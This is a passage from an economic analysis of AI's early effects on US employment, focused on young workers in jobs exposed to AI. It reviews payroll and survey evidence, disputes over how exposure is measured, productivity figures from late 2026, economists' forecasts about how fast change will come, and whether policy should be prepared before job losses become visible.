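Remote work is a harder explanation to dismiss. Firms might hire fewer beginners when no one is in the office to train them. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, the economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found a link. They also found a gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists. Differences in the data may explain the disagreement.

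Adjusting for education halves the gap. If the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, or demand for them weakened for some other reason unrelated to AI, the adjustment correctly removes an effect that AI didn't cause. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The economists treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as a range. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap of 8 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

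A general shortage of new jobs could produce a similar pattern. Since 2022, American firms have hired and dismissed fewer people, which hurts those looking for a first job. People usually enter highly exposed occupations after college, so a hiring slowdown would affect workers in their early twenties more in those occupations than in jobs people enter at 18. However, the economists found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree.

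The gap was already changing before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose strongly relative to other jobs, reaching about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The end of the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, can explain the first 13 points of that fall. The economists argue that a return to normal would have stopped there, whereas the decline continued for another 17 points. This is a good reply to the temporary-boom explanation, but a long-term decline in office jobs would also have continued past the old level.

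The most important uncertainty may be whether the result applies to the whole country. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than average and have more jobs exposed to AI. Their payroll records show a gap of 13 points, but the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows only about 2 points for roughly the same period (2022 to 2024), with a margin of error that includes zero.

In professional, information and financial services, the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll records. The two sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing much better than others. Part of this difference comes from the Census Bureau's revised population estimates. The gap therefore appears real in much of office work, but multiplying 19 percent by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs would probably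 exaggerate the national loss.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of their revision, says that no single study should count as definitive evidence. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* is more sceptical, calling the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. "Premature" seems fair for claims about exactly how many jobs AI has removed, but too strong for the narrower claim that employers are hiring fewer young people into these jobs.

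### Programmers, new graduates and firms that adopt AI

Programming is one of the occupations where AI has improved fastest, so its effects should appear early there. In *AI and Coder Employment*, a study for the Federal Reserve Board, Crane and Soto (2026) used a monthly household survey to track programming-heavy occupations. These occupations make up about 3.7 percent of American workers, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Crane and Soto found that employment in them has grown much more slowly since ChatGPT's release.

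Crane and Soto adjusted for how each industry was doing, in case programmers had suffered only because they worked in struggling industries, and the slowdown remained. They concluded that something specific to programming had happened around the time of ChatGPT's release. That supports an AI effect, but a correction after heavy pandemic hiring of programmers could have produced the same pattern.

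The number of programmers was still growing, so this is a slowdown in job creation rather than mass displacement. Even a severe loss would be hard to see in the Yale index. If a fifth of these jobs disappeared and the workers moved to other occupations, the index would rise by only about 0.7 points.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses data from outside ADP's clients to compare new graduates by the AI exposure of their college majors. For the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them started in lower-paying sectors.

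The fall in earnings is compatible with the ADP records, in which base pay hardly changed, because those records follow pay in particular jobs. A graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of at a bank can earn less without either employer changing its pay.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can give a more favourable picture. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) found that sales and employment later grew faster at American firms that invested more in AI during the 2010s. The growth came mainly from new products. Language models could do little office work then, so today's firms may use AI quite differently.

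We also can't infer what happens to total employment from growth at firms that adopt AI. Suppose an insurer uses AI to process claims cheaply, wins customers from a rival and hires 100 people, while the rival dismisses 150. A study of the first insurer alone would find that AI had created jobs, although the two firms together employ 50 fewer people. A firm that is already growing can also more easily afford to try AI, so its later hiring may have little to do with the technology.

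ADP removes its clients' names from its records, so researchers cannot identify the firms that use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest Claude use relative to their labour force, and fell least in the states with the lowest. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but states with heavy AI use may also have more technology firms and remote workers.

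### Why measures of AI exposure disagree

Most of these studies depend on deciding which jobs are exposed to AI. In *AI Exposure* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compares five measures that researchers use:

| Source of the measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Records of conversations with Claude | tasks for which people use Claude |
| Records of conversations with Microsoft Copilot | tasks for which people use Copilot |
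| Ratings by human experts | skills that AI could have in principle |
| Ratings by ChatGPT | tasks with which ChatGPT could help |
| Job advertisements | employers' demand for AI skills |

The last three generally give higher scores than the first two because they don't measure whether workers actually use AI or whether it is worth the cost. For example, a tax preparer's clients might forbid sending their records to an AI company. A rating based on what AI could do would still put the job near the top, while one based on conversations might put it much lower. Both could be accurate, since the first describes what might happen to the job later and the second what is happening now.

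Usage records are also biased. Claude is popular with programmers, so its conversations overstate programming's share of all AI use. A law firm might use another company's model every day without appearing in the records.

*How Exposed Is Your Job to AI* (Slok, 2026) reports that measures of AI exposure agree on jobs with little exposure, such as hairdressing and dancing, and disagree most about highly exposed jobs, such as tax preparation and telemarketing. Slok attributes the disagreement to the mix of tasks in highly exposed jobs. AI can do some of them but others are hard to automate, so the score depends on how a researcher counts them.

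Even a single method can give very different results. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* describes an experiment in which economists gave the same official task descriptions to GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The share of occupations rated as highly exposed ranged from 14 to 51 percent, depending on the model. A claim that AI threatens half of all occupations may therefore depend on who or what rated them.

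The Canaries result holds despite some of these differences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, and employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent each time. But desk jobs that require reading, writing and analysis score high on most measures, so all of them could show employment falling in exposed jobs even if the cause were something other than AI that affects desk jobs.

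The conclusion can also depend on which measure and which workers a study uses. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of conversations with Claude to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a large gap in young workers' employment and little change in base pay.

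Edlich and Slok may have found no employment effect because they looked at whole occupations, where young workers are too few to change the totals much. The disagreement over pay is harder to explain. Base pay in the ADP records excludes bonuses and overtime, which could explain it, but Edlich and Slok found the largest effects among low-paid workers, who generally receive smaller bonuses than high earners. Until researchers settle this, the evidence that AI has reduced pay is weaker than the evidence that it has reduced hiring of young workers.

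### Productivity and unemployment in late 2026

If AI were already transforming the economy, productivity, or output per hour, should be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate is that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 5 November 2026). An annual rate assumes the quarter's pace continues for a full year, so productivity rose by about 0.9 percent over the three months.

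Quarterly figures are volatile, and the bureau often revises them. On 8 December, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it raised the estimate to 4.9 percent, the highest rate since the third quarter of 2020. Growth over the whole year is a steadier measure. The bureau first estimated it at 2.1 percent, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and then revised it to 2.4 percent.

| Period | Annual growth in US output per hour |
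|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| 1995–2004, the computer surge | 2.8% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the 2010s, but more slowly than during the computer surge. The period since 2019 includes the pandemic and nearly three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all of the improvement.

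In surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming, workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them grew by the equivalent of 0.8 percent of all working hours in about a year and a half. If those estimates are right and workers used all the extra time to produce more, AI was adding about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That is more than steam added in Britain even in its best decades.

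By this rough comparison, AI's early contribution is unusually large. But the figure for AI relies on workers' guesses about how much time they save, whereas the figures for steam come from growth accounting. Some workers may also spend the saved time on breaks or on checking the AI's mistakes. But official statistics may understate the benefits while firms reorganise, as they may have done when Solow complained that computers weren't showing up in the productivity statistics.

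Another figure in the December release could be an early sign of automation. Workers received 52.7 percent of business output as pay and benefits, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Automation would reduce that share, but so would anything else that raised profits. The share had also been falling since the early 2000s, long before generative AI.

U.S. unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, but hiring had stalled and the country lost 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. We would expect low unemployment and weak hiring together if firms were keeping their staff but taking on few new people, whatever their reason.

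### What the figures can rule out

These figures rule out a large transformation already under way in the American economy. Mass displacement would have raised unemployment or moved many workers between occupations, and an output boom would have pushed productivity growth far above 2.4 percent. The J-curve could hide part of an economic gain, but not millions of job losses.

They can't rule out a fast transformation that starts later, because a process that becomes very large can begin with small numbers. The table gives two invented paths for the share of American jobs that AI eliminates each year. The annual loss grows by 0.2 percentage points each year on the slow path and triples each year on the fast path.

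| Year | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2026 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2027 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 2028 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 2029 | 0.9% | 8.1% |

The two paths are identical through 2026. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so a loss of 0.3 percent is about 480,000 over a year, less than a third of the layoffs in an ordinary month. That would hardly show up in national statistics. Three years later, the fast path eliminates about 13 million jobs in a single year.

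One possible reason for losses to keep tripling, as they do on the fast path, is that firms move from giving employees chatbots to redesigning whole processes around AI. The Yale researchers consider this the bigger risk to jobs, and they point to data from Anthropic. About half of the conversations with its Claude chatbot helped people with their own work, but 77 percent of the tasks that businesses ran by connecting their software directly to Claude were for automation. A customer service department that connects AI to its phone lines could suddenly need far fewer people, even after years in which chatbots had barely changed its staffing.

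In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, economic growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. American business output has grown by 2.7 percent a year since late 2019, so growth would have to increase more than fivefold in about four years. None of the earlier technologies raised growth nearly that quickly across a whole economy.

Payroll records may give the earliest warning of displacement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the Canaries Dashboard, which now tracks employment every month by age and exposure to AI. So far the employment gap between more and less exposed jobs is largest among workers aged 22 to 25 and comes from reduced hiring. If the gap spread to workers in their forties, or firms began dismissing staff in exposed jobs at a higher rate, that would be the clearest sign yet that displacement had begun.

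## How did economists judge the comparison with past technologies?

The figures up to late 2026 fit both a slow transition and the early years of a fast one, so economists' views of AI's pace depend heavily on how much they trust the record of earlier technologies. Korinek's "only a few years" appears to be a minority view. Among the signatories who have spoken about timing, Erik Brynjolfsson comes closest to it, while Daron Acemoglu and Tyler Cowen expect fairly modest effects on growth. In a survey that ended in February 2026, most economists who gave numerical forecasts expected economic growth to stay close to its usual rate.

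### What signatories said about pace

Apart from the four organisers, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release quotes only two signatories, Acemoglu and Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate at New York University. Spence called for an "all hands on deck" approach because of the speed of advances in AI and the uncertainty about "the magnitude and timing of the impacts". He was referring to the speed of progress in AI's capabilities, and did not predict that the economic effects would come quickly. Acemoglu's remark was about redirecting AI and did not mention speed.

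Brynjolfsson had been more definite in April, in a *New York Times* article that Oman Observer reprinted. He said that new technologies sometimes take decades to raise productivity, but added, "I don't think it's going to be decades this time." He co-authored the J-curve theory, so he knows why such delays happen. But "not decades" could still mean ten or fifteen years, much longer than Korinek's few years. The same article describes Brynjolfsson as unusually confident about AI's impact and Korinek as an outlier in being willing to consider extreme scenarios, so neither organiser is a good guide to what the typical economist thinks.

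On the day of the statement, Brynjolfsson told the *Times* that there had been "a notable change in the profession", as quoted in Platformer. The April article gives examples. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago was sceptical when ChatGPT came out but changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could work through a problem step by step. Others did so in early 2026, after Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and AI agents became widely available.

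The main change was in how seriously economists took the possibility of disruption. Daniel Rock, another of the economists behind the J-curve theory, said that AI had not yet hit the labour market but that he thought it would. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab still expected delays, and pointed out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after the technology to replace them existed.

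Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, signed the statement but forecast a much smaller change than an industrial revolution. In a talk in May 2026, he argued that "human bottlenecks" would limit AI to raising growth from about 2 to about 2.5 percent a year, according to the event's description in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). The extra half point would make the economy about 10 percent larger after twenty years than it would otherwise have been, a large gain but one that few people would call an unprecedented transformation.

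Two days after the statement came out, Cowen interviewed Acemoglu on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (*Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, 2026). The computer boom of the late 1990s had added at least half a percentage point to productivity growth, and Cowen said he would be shocked if AI added less than that. He also rejected what he called the "crazy utopian or dystopian estimates".

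A month before the statement, Paul Krugman, another signatory, asked in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026) why the gains from computers took so long to arrive and whether they had lasted only ten years. He therefore knew the case for delay well when he signed, but that doesn't show how long he expects the gains from AI to take.

### Acemoglu's forecast and his signature

Acemoglu's signature attracted attention because he had made one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.55 percent over a decade and GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported that Acemoglu was still giving those figures three weeks before the statement. The forecast dates from a 2024 paper. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and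 colleagues, 2026) puts that paper's estimate slightly higher, at about 0.07 percentage points a year.

The low figure comes from multiplying the share of work that AI takes over by how much cheaper AI makes it. Acemoglu expected firms to find it profitable to automate about 5 percent of tasks. If AI does those tasks 11 percent more cheaply, the economy saves 0.05 × 0.11, or 0.55 percent. Doubling the share of tasks to 10 percent raises the gain only to 1.1 percent over the decade. To reach Cowen's half a point a year, or about 5 percent over the decade, AI would have to do those tasks at half the present cost.

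This helps explain why Acemoglu, though impressed by recent models, told Cowen that he would now revise his forecast up "a little bit, but not radically". The models had advanced faster than he had expected in 2024, but the applications that most firms need in order to use them had developed "pretty sluggishly". He thought AI agents might change this within two or three years by giving small and medium-sized firms programs they could buy off the shelf. He called that a potential game-changer, but still expected adoption to be somewhat slow.

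His other remarks from 2026 were similar. In May he said his view had not changed much in two years, according to Digital Today. In August he said there was little evidence of wide adoption outside programming and that employment in customer service had barely changed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*).

Yet Acemoglu also said that AI is moving faster than the Industrial Revolution did, in a June *New York Times* discussion, Acemoglu, Mollick and colleagues (2026), *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I.-Human Work Force*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, remarked that nobody had set up a committee to run the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu replied that its early stages had brought child deaths in coal mines and falling wages for many workers, and that AI was now "changing things much faster" and in many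 sectors at once. He also described "huge bottlenecks" in manufacturing, health care and education, and said that each small step of factory automation takes a great deal of engineering work.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a technology can displace many workers while adding little to output. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $100 for a task that an AI system can do for $89. The firm saves $11, which is all the economy gains at first, but the clerk loses $100 of income. If AI took over a tenth of American jobs within ten years at the same rate of saving, about 16 million people would have to find other work, and productivity would rise by roughly 1 percent. Low growth forecasts therefore don't imply that workers will have plenty of time to adapt.

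Acemoglu's expectations about jobs seem to have risen more than his productivity forecast. In late 2024 he expected AI to be ready to take over, or heavily aid, only about 5 percent of jobs over the next decade, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim that AI would "definitely" be able to do 10 percent. Guggenheim summarized this as 10 percent job displacement, which goes further than the quote, since employers may not use AI for every job it can do.

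Acemoglu explained why he signed in a post on X, which the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. He had not felt able to sign the first version, and "had a hand in revising it" after the organisers approached him. He cared most about the ending, which calls for steering AI to complement people, as he had advocated for over a decade. Smith guesses that Acemoglu supplied this part, but Acemoglu did not say which words he changed. His signature is good evidence that he wants AI redirected, but weak evidence that he expects a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution.

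Acemoglu's productivity forecast may also prove too low. By mid-2026, American workers estimated that AI was saving them time equal to 2.2 percent of all working hours. If employers turned half of that time into extra output, AI had already raised productivity by more than he expected it to by 2034. Workers may be overestimating the savings, and the forecast was so low that AI could exceed it several times over and still fall far short of an industrial revolution.

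### McAfee's objection to "vastly shorter"

Andrew McAfee has studied technology and the economy with Brynjolfsson for fifteen years and founded a company with him. When Brynjolfsson asked him to sign the statement, McAfee declined and instead published an edited version of it in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*.

McAfee's objection is narrower than general scepticism about AI. He accepted the statement's first point and would have used a stronger verb than "may". He also thought it too weak to say that AI "could" transform the economy. In his view, AI is clearly a general-purpose technology, so a transformation is "somewhere between likely and certain".

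McAfee objected to the words "vastly shorter time frame". He wondered whether they meant years instead of decades, and whether anyone should expect so large a change by 2030. "I truly don't think so," he wrote. His version of the statement dropped the comparison with the Industrial Revolution and placed AI among "previous world-changing technologies". It still said that AI's benefits and shocks "might come quickly", because the technology is improving so fast.

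McAfee also complained that the statement mentioned risks before benefits, and he opposed its call to steer AI in advance. He cited a rise in software job advertisements, fairly low unemployment among young workers, and faster hiring at firms that adopt AI as evidence that the effects might be mild. These figures are relevant to how harmful AI has been so far, but they are weak evidence about how fast the transformation will be, since jobs could also grow during a rapid boom.

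A defender of the statement could reply that it doesn't set a 2030 deadline. It compares AI only with the Industrial Revolution, so a thirty-year transformation lasting into the 2050s would still fit its wording. On this reading, McAfee was really disputing Korinek's sentence in the press release, which does refer to a few years.

A thirty-year AI transition would be faster than the Industrial Revolution but slower than the computer transition, which took about twenty-five years from the microprocessor. The signatories can therefore defend "vastly shorter" by comparing AI with the slowest transition, but then the phrase no longer supports the idea that AI leaves societies less time than every earlier technology did. AI's speed would be unprecedented only on McAfee's reading of the phrase, and he thinks the claim is probably wrong when read that way.

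### Cochrane's case from earlier inventions

John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution mocked the statement on X and explained his reasons at more length on a Cato Institute podcast. He hopes AI will be one of the defining technologies of the age, as the internet was in the 1990s and the steam engine in the 1830s. But he expects it to follow the same course as they did, with productivity rising slowly and people moving into new work.

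Cochrane's first argument is that workers displaced by earlier inventions found other things to do. He mentioned the monks who copied books before printing, the drivers of horse-drawn wagons, and farm workers after the tractor arrived. New machines make each worker more productive, which makes goods cheaper, so firms sell more and often need more workers. New industries that nobody had foreseen also appear. In the long run, Cochrane worries about wages, not the number of jobs.

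According to the podcast's automatic transcript, Cochrane said that 70 percent of Americans worked on farms in 1900. The share of workers in agriculture was actually about 40 percent that year and had been near 70 percent in the early nineteenth century. The correct figure still supports his main point, because farming employs less than 2 percent of American workers today and the country doesn't have mass unemployment.

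But the farm example also shows why speed matters. Agriculture's share of employment fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to about 4 percent in 1970, or roughly half a percentage point a year. Many farmers could work until they retired while their children took jobs in town. In today's workforce of about 160 million, half a point a year is 800,000 people. If the same shift took ten years instead of seventy, nearly 6 million people would have to change occupation every year.

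A defender of the statement could accept all of Cochrane's examples, because they show that economies create new work when they have decades to do it. Korinek worries that this time they may not have that long. Cochrane acknowledged that skilled weavers lost wages when power looms arrived, and he expects AI to make "our children and grandchildren" dramatically better off. The weavers' grandchildren did live better than the weavers had, but those gains came too late to help people who were weaving in 1820.

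Cochrane's second argument is that long-run growth has been remarkably stable. American growth has usually been around 2 percent a year, rising at times to 3 or 3.5 percent. Even inventions as important as electricity, cars and computers did not produce sustained growth anywhere near 10 or 15 percent. This record is strong evidence against confident predictions that growth will soon reach such rates.

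The stable growth record is weaker evidence against the statement, for two reasons. First, it covers a period after industrialisation had begun, whereas the statement compares AI to the Industrial Revolution itself, which raised growth in living standards from almost nothing to a steady rate. Second, the record includes no technology that could replace human thinking in general, as Korinek thinks AI might.

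Ryan Bourne, the podcast's host, asked Cochrane whether this time might be different. "There's always a possibility, but we don't know," Cochrane answered. His answer is close to the statement's second point, which is only a claim about what could happen. He disagrees more sharply with the third point, because he thinks governments should wait until they can see a problem before acting.

### What economists forecast when asked for numbers

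An open letter attracts people who agree with it, so surveys give a better idea of what the profession expects. The most detailed is by Karger and colleagues, who collected forecasts between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The researchers chose economists who study AI or technological change, along with well-known economists, including Nobel laureates, rather than a random sample of the profession.

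Karger and colleagues separated the two questions that open letters tend to run together, namely what AI will be able to do and how the economy will respond. They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
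- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The researchers also told respondents that the scenarios described AI's capabilities, and that regulation or practical difficulties could delay their use.

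On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. They then forecast the economy twice, first based on their own view of AI's likely progress and then assuming the rapid scenario happens. The table shows the median forecasts for 2050, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

| | 2025 | 2050, on economists' own expectations | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
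|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in US GDP | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58% | 55% |

The forecast of 2.5 percent growth is higher than most official forecasts but close to recent growth rates. The median forecasts from AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public were the same, so economists weren't alone in expecting ordinary growth.

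The last column assumes that machines could do most human work by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people, yet the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050. That would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the economists' ordinary forecast. They expected AI to cause about half of the fall in the workforce share, equivalent to around 10 million jobs. The researchers point out that both changes have historical parallels. The last ten-year period in which US growth averaged more than 3.5 percent was 1992 to 2001.

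Many respondents cited earlier technologies as a reason for not forecasting faster growth. Some said productivity gains came several decades after electricity, cars or personal computers spread. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, shortages of energy and chips, and the fact that no developed country has sustained growth above 10 percent. Those with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

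The economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario than these medians suggest. Their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 under that scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent, which leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 percent. Multiplying that by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives a rough estimate of a little over 1 percent for the chance of both. This estimate leaves out fast growth that occurs outside the rapid scenario or ends before 2050, but it suggests that the typical economist in the survey thought explosive growth very unlikely.

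Faster progress in AI might not change these forecasts much. Tom Cunningham, one of the statement's organisers, argued in 2025 that economists disagree about AI's effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues found instead that most of the disagreement in long-run forecasts was between people imagining equally capable AI. Differences between the scenarios accounted for only 5.2 percent of the spread, according to a summary that Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

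The survey is already somewhat dated. By November 2026 the best models could complete about half of METR's software tasks that take a person a working week. That brings one part of the moderate scenario for 2030 much closer, though the models are still less reliable than people. An economist who saw those results might well put the chance of rapid progress above 14 percent. But one who expects firms to take decades to reorganise around any technology would have little reason to raise a growth forecast much.

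In a smaller survey in June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs, according to Platformer. Eight expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. With so few respondents, one economist changing their answer would shift the result by about six percentage points. The question also covered only the net change, so an economist who expected no net loss could still expect millions of people to change occupation within a few years.

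### Expecting gradual change and signing anyway

In April, Cowen called the forecasts by Karger and colleagues the best available "for some while", and in July he signed the statement. The two positions are consistent because the forecasts describe what economists think is most likely, while the statement describes what could happen.

Take an economist who sees a 90 percent chance that AI will displace 1 percent of American workers over the next ten years, and a 10 percent chance that it will displace 20 percent. With 160 million workers, that means either 1.6 million people or 32 million. Asked for a forecast, the economist would say 1 percent. The average outcome, weighted by probability, looks quite different:

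| Outcome | Chance | Workers displaced | Chance × workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 90% | 1.6 million | 1.4 million |
| Rapid change | 10% | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| Weighted average | | | 4.6 million |

More than two-thirds of the expected displacement comes from the outcome the economist thinks unlikely. Such an economist could reasonably predict gradual change and also sign a warning about rapid change. If a hundred economists shared this view, a survey would report a median forecast of 1 percent, and readers who saw only the median would not know the economists were worried.

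The same reasoning limits what we can learn from the signatures. If the economist put the chance of rapid change at 1 percent instead of 10, rapid change would account for only about a sixth of the expected displacement, but the economist could still truthfully sign a statement that it "could" happen. Someone who thought rapid change almost certain could sign it too. Finding out how many signatories share Korinek's view would require asking each of them for a probability and a date.

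## Does a shorter transition justify acting before its effects are visible?

An economist can sign a warning about rapid change without saying which policies would help. If AI may leave only a few years to adjust, governments have good reason to improve their data now and to prepare unemployment support that expands automatically. Speed is a much weaker reason for steering AI towards particular uses or slowing it down. The case for those policies depends on other claims, about how markets fail and how much governments can predict.

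### How pace affects the number of dismissals

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and has to shrink by 20 percent. Each year, 3 percent of its workers retire or leave for other reasons. The table shows how much of the reduction these departures could achieve if employers replaced nobody.

| Length of transition | Workers who would leave anyway | Workers whom employers must dismiss or move |
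|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 70% | none |
| 10 years | 26% | none |
| 5 years | 14% | 6% |
| 3 years | 9% | 11% |

Over 40 years, employers could reach the target while still filling about four of every five vacancies. Over 5 years, about 6,000 people would have to lose their jobs or move to other work even if employers stopped hiring completely.

The pace of the transition affects dismissals here only if the transition takes less than about seven years. No existing workers lose their jobs if it takes 10 to 40 years, but 6,000 do if it takes five. A transition that took Korinek's "only a few years" would therefore require thousands of dismissals.

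Even the slower transitions would hurt newcomers. If the transition took ten years, employers would fill only about a quarter of their vacancies, so most people hoping to enter the occupation would have to look elsewhere. American payroll records since 2022 similarly show that employers have hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, while departures have not risen.

The result depends heavily on turnover. If 5 percent of workers left each year, five years would be long enough to avoid dismissals. But people leave more readily when other employers are hiring, so turnover could fall if AI affected many occupations at once. The size of the reduction also matters, since avoiding dismissals would take about 23 years if the occupation had to shrink by half.

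### Does waiting for certainty mean arriving too late?

Korinek's warning that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" depends on how long job losses take to become severe after the first clear evidence of them, and on how long a government needs to build its response. If severe losses come two years after the evidence and the response takes four years to build, a government that waits for the evidence will leave people without help for two years.

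American unemployment insurance gives some idea of the second. Each state runs its own system, and benefits usually last up to 26 weeks. In April 2021 Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet proposed overhauling a system that Wyden called "broken for decades" (Senate Finance Committee, *Wyden, Bennet Unveil Unemployment Insurance Overhaul*, 2021). In October 2023 they introduced a bill that would have tied extra weeks of benefits to economic conditions (Senate Finance Committee, *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance*, 2023). In July 2025 Wyden and six other senators introduced the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), which went to committee. Wyden introduced another bill in October 2026, five and a half years after the first proposal.

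The pandemic looks like a counterexample, because Congress passed emergency benefits within weeks in 2020. But in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards describes how about 22.5 million people lost their jobs and had to rely on a broken unemployment insurance system. Congress tried to repair it "on the fly" while also sending out cheques and protecting tenants from eviction. The economy regained its size fairly quickly, but the labour market took three years to recover.

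Congress can therefore spend money fast in an emergency, but it has to send the money through whatever system already exists. State offices "routinely struggled to keep up" with claims, Wyden said in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Crapo Release Framework of Unemployment Insurance Program Improvements* (2024). The pandemic was also sudden and had an obvious cause. If AI removed jobs over several years and economists disagreed about the cause, Congress might never feel it had to act.

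New official data can also take a long time to produce. Senator Jim Banks introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025, and senators were still discussing it at a hearing on 29 July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and require employers to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Even after such a bill passes, statisticians have to write and test the questions, then collect at least two rounds of answers to measure a change.

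Private data can arrive sooner. Lichtenberg reports that the Canaries Dashboard already follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. However, the dashboard can't show which employers use AI. At the July hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University suggested linking businesses' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, which would provide that information.

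In both cases, most of the delay so far has been political. Congress might move faster if unemployment were rising, so these cases don't prove that the work itself takes many years. But they do show that American legislators are unlikely to finish a reform quickly while the problem is still hypothetical, which is what Korinek advises them to do.

### Cochrane's case for waiting

John Cochrane told the Cato Institute podcast that governments can "react to these things in real time". He compared AI with early aeroplanes, which were dangerous. Orville Wright did not have to ask a regulator how to set the flaps, and people made flying safer by fixing problems as they found them.

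However, a plane crash is easy to see, and investigators can usually find its cause. Job displacement is harder to see because it can be severe for one group of workers while national unemployment stays low. Reacting in real time also works much better with preparation. Aviation became safer partly because investigators, maintenance records and reporting rules were in place before the next crash.

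Cochrane's deeper worry is that early intervention does lasting damage. He argued that vague fears stopped the growth of nuclear power for a generation and kept genetically modified crops out of Europe. Governments also tend to protect existing businesses, as when cities defended taxis against Uber. Cochrane expects that if officials had to approve chatbots before release, they would use that power to censor them.

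These examples are good reasons to be careful about restricting AI. But they have little bearing on surveys or unemployment benefits, which don't prevent anyone from building or using AI.

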